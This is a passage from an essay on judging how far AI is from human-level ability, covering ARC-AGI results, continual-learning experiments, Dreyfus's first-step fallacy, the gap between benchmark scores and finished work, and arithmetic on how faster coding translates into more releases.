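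Recent results have weakened the part of Chollet's argument that concerns current AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a January report on the competition, still found that models' knowledge limited how well they could reason. In March, when leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the test. ARC Prize reports that with the Provider Adapter harness it used an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human standard. Stored answers can't easily explain that result, because the games were private and the model had to discover the rules.

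Still, the number of moves measures only the experience gained within a game. Under Chollet's definition, a model's training data also belongs in the denominator, including any practice on similar games, and models are trained on far more text than any person could read. But a human player brings priors from evolution and years of childhood, and it isn't obvious how to put these on the same scale as training data.

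*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the separate problem that a test of intelligence made up of one kind of abstract puzzle may measure talent for that kind of puzzle rather than intelligence. If so, Chollet's tests are open to the same complaint about construct validity as GLUE.

Learning a rule is also different from retaining it. *PotARCin* (2026) points out that "skill acquisition" in Chollet's sense covers learning within one task, not over a longer period. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested longer-term learning with a stream of ARC puzzles, followed by 100 new ones that combined the same basic operations, so a model could apply any useful lessons it had stored. None of the harnesses that saved notes or programs gave a Qwen model a measurable advantage on the new puzzles. Qwen couldn't even use the notes of another model, GLM, which had solved 98% of the stream.

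Updating Qwen's weights did increase the number of new puzzles it solved, from 31 out of 100 with neither training nor memory to between 47 and 52. The gain on new puzzles was about half the gain on practised ones. This is some evidence that changing the weights works better than saving notes, which the earlier tests of continual learning had left open. The evidence comes from one model, though, and a stronger one might make better use of notes.

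### Progress on the parts and progress towards the whole

The straight-line estimate rests on the assumption that every gain in AI research brings human-level AI closer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this assumption the first-step fallacy. An early success may not lie on any continuous path to human intelligence, in which case more work of the same kind won't get there. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared the assumption to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get higher, but nobody could predict the date of a moon landing from its climbing speed.

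AI has a long history of such first steps. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and colleagues proposed the General Problem Solver, hoping it would handle a wide range of problems. Raji and colleagues note that when it failed, people mostly blamed how it was built and kept the idea. Newell also expected a chess program to need the planning and learning that human players use, but Deep Blue did without most of that. Chollet concludes that there is "no clear path from the specific to the general".

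Even if machines had every human ability separately, somebody would still have to combine them in one system. *Continual-ARC* shows that this can go wrong. Before any training, Qwen solved 31 of the new puzzles when it started fresh each time, but only 18 in a harness that gave it tools and memory, apparently because it hadn't learned to use them. After training, it did better than in either condition, so the parts can work together, but adding one doesn't always improve the system.

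The main reply to Dreyfus is that developers no longer build a separate system for each ability. AlphaZero needed a separate copy for each game, but GPT-6 Astra took tests of research mathematics, unfamiliar games, and professional work with documents and pictures without anyone having to combine separate programs. Skills also carry over to some extent. For example, training small models on one collection of games helped them with another. Both results would be unexpected if success in each domain were unrelated to success in the others.

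Dreyfus's objection is therefore much weaker against these models than it was against Deep Blue. It keeps some force where progress still depends on separate systems, as with driverless cars and warehouse robots. It also applies to lasting memory, where the AGI Score showed no progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

### From test results to finished work

Employers care about finished work, and a high score doesn't guarantee it. In 2012 the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, whom Raji and colleagues quote, observed that "legions" of researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms from standard datasets, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. She added that 80% accuracy might be enough for irises, but anyone planning to eat a mushroom may want 99% or more. A table that lists 80% for both tasks doesn't show that difference. Chollet similarly notes that the programs that win Kaggle competitions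 are often too specialised to use on the real problem.

The gap should be smallest in programming, where models are strong and many benchmarks use real code. But according to OpenAI's second audit, the problems in these benchmarks often came out of long discussions between a project's maintainers. The benchmarks replace those discussions with a fixed description and hidden tests. A programmer also has to find out what users need, choose between possible changes and get colleagues to accept the result.

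Simple arithmetic shows why faster coding may produce only a little more software. If coding takes up a share p of the work on a release and AI makes it s times as fast, the number of releases in the same working time rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, 30 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the total falls to 73 hours and the team can produce 37% more releases in the same time. Even instant coding would raise output by only 43%. If the team also needs ten extra hours to review what the AI wrote, the gain falls from 37% to about 20%. The amount of code could multiply many times while the number of releases rose by a fifth, and those releases might not attract any more users.

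Defenders of the scores reply that adoption lags behind ability. A firm has to decide who checks the machine's work and who is responsible for its mistakes, and may have to retrain staff or change contracts. This can take years, so a small effect on output is weak evidence that the machine can't do the work. The reply is reasonable, but defenders could use it alone to explain away any disappointing result indefinitely.

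One way to separate the two explanations is to give a model the actual work and judge what it produces. Epoch AI came close to this in November when it tested models on its own work, and none met the standard for an employee. Slow adoption can't explain that result, although the tasks of one small institute are a narrow sample. The low scores on GDPx support the same conclusion, but they lack a human comparison. Researchers could also follow firms that adopted AI early. If slow adoption is the main cause, their output should rise well above that of similar firms once they have reorganised.

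### Two ways to misjudge the distance

A review can be too optimistic because it omits a domain in which machines fail. Human-level AI requires every ability in the definition, so a system that lacks even one doesn't qualify. Suppose machines match people on everything a reviewer has tested, but five necessary abilities have no good test. If machines have an independent 80% chance of matching people on each of the five, they have only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of matching people on all of them. Humanity's First Exam reduces this risk by looking for weak spots, but it can find only those that short questions can reveal.

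A review can also make AI seem less important than it is, because a machine can have large effects without matching people in every domain. Claude Opus 4.6 raised more money than professional canvassers, and Waymo's cars seem to be safer than the average driver, but neither system needed to be able to do unrelated tasks such as folding laundry.

A serious weakness is therefore strong evidence against a claim of human-level AI but only weak evidence against a claim that AI will soon change people's lives. The reviewer should look at the slowest domain to assess the first claim, but the fastest may matter more for the second. In the invented example, parcel packing kept human-level AI five years away, but a machine would match the clerks who copy letters within a year.
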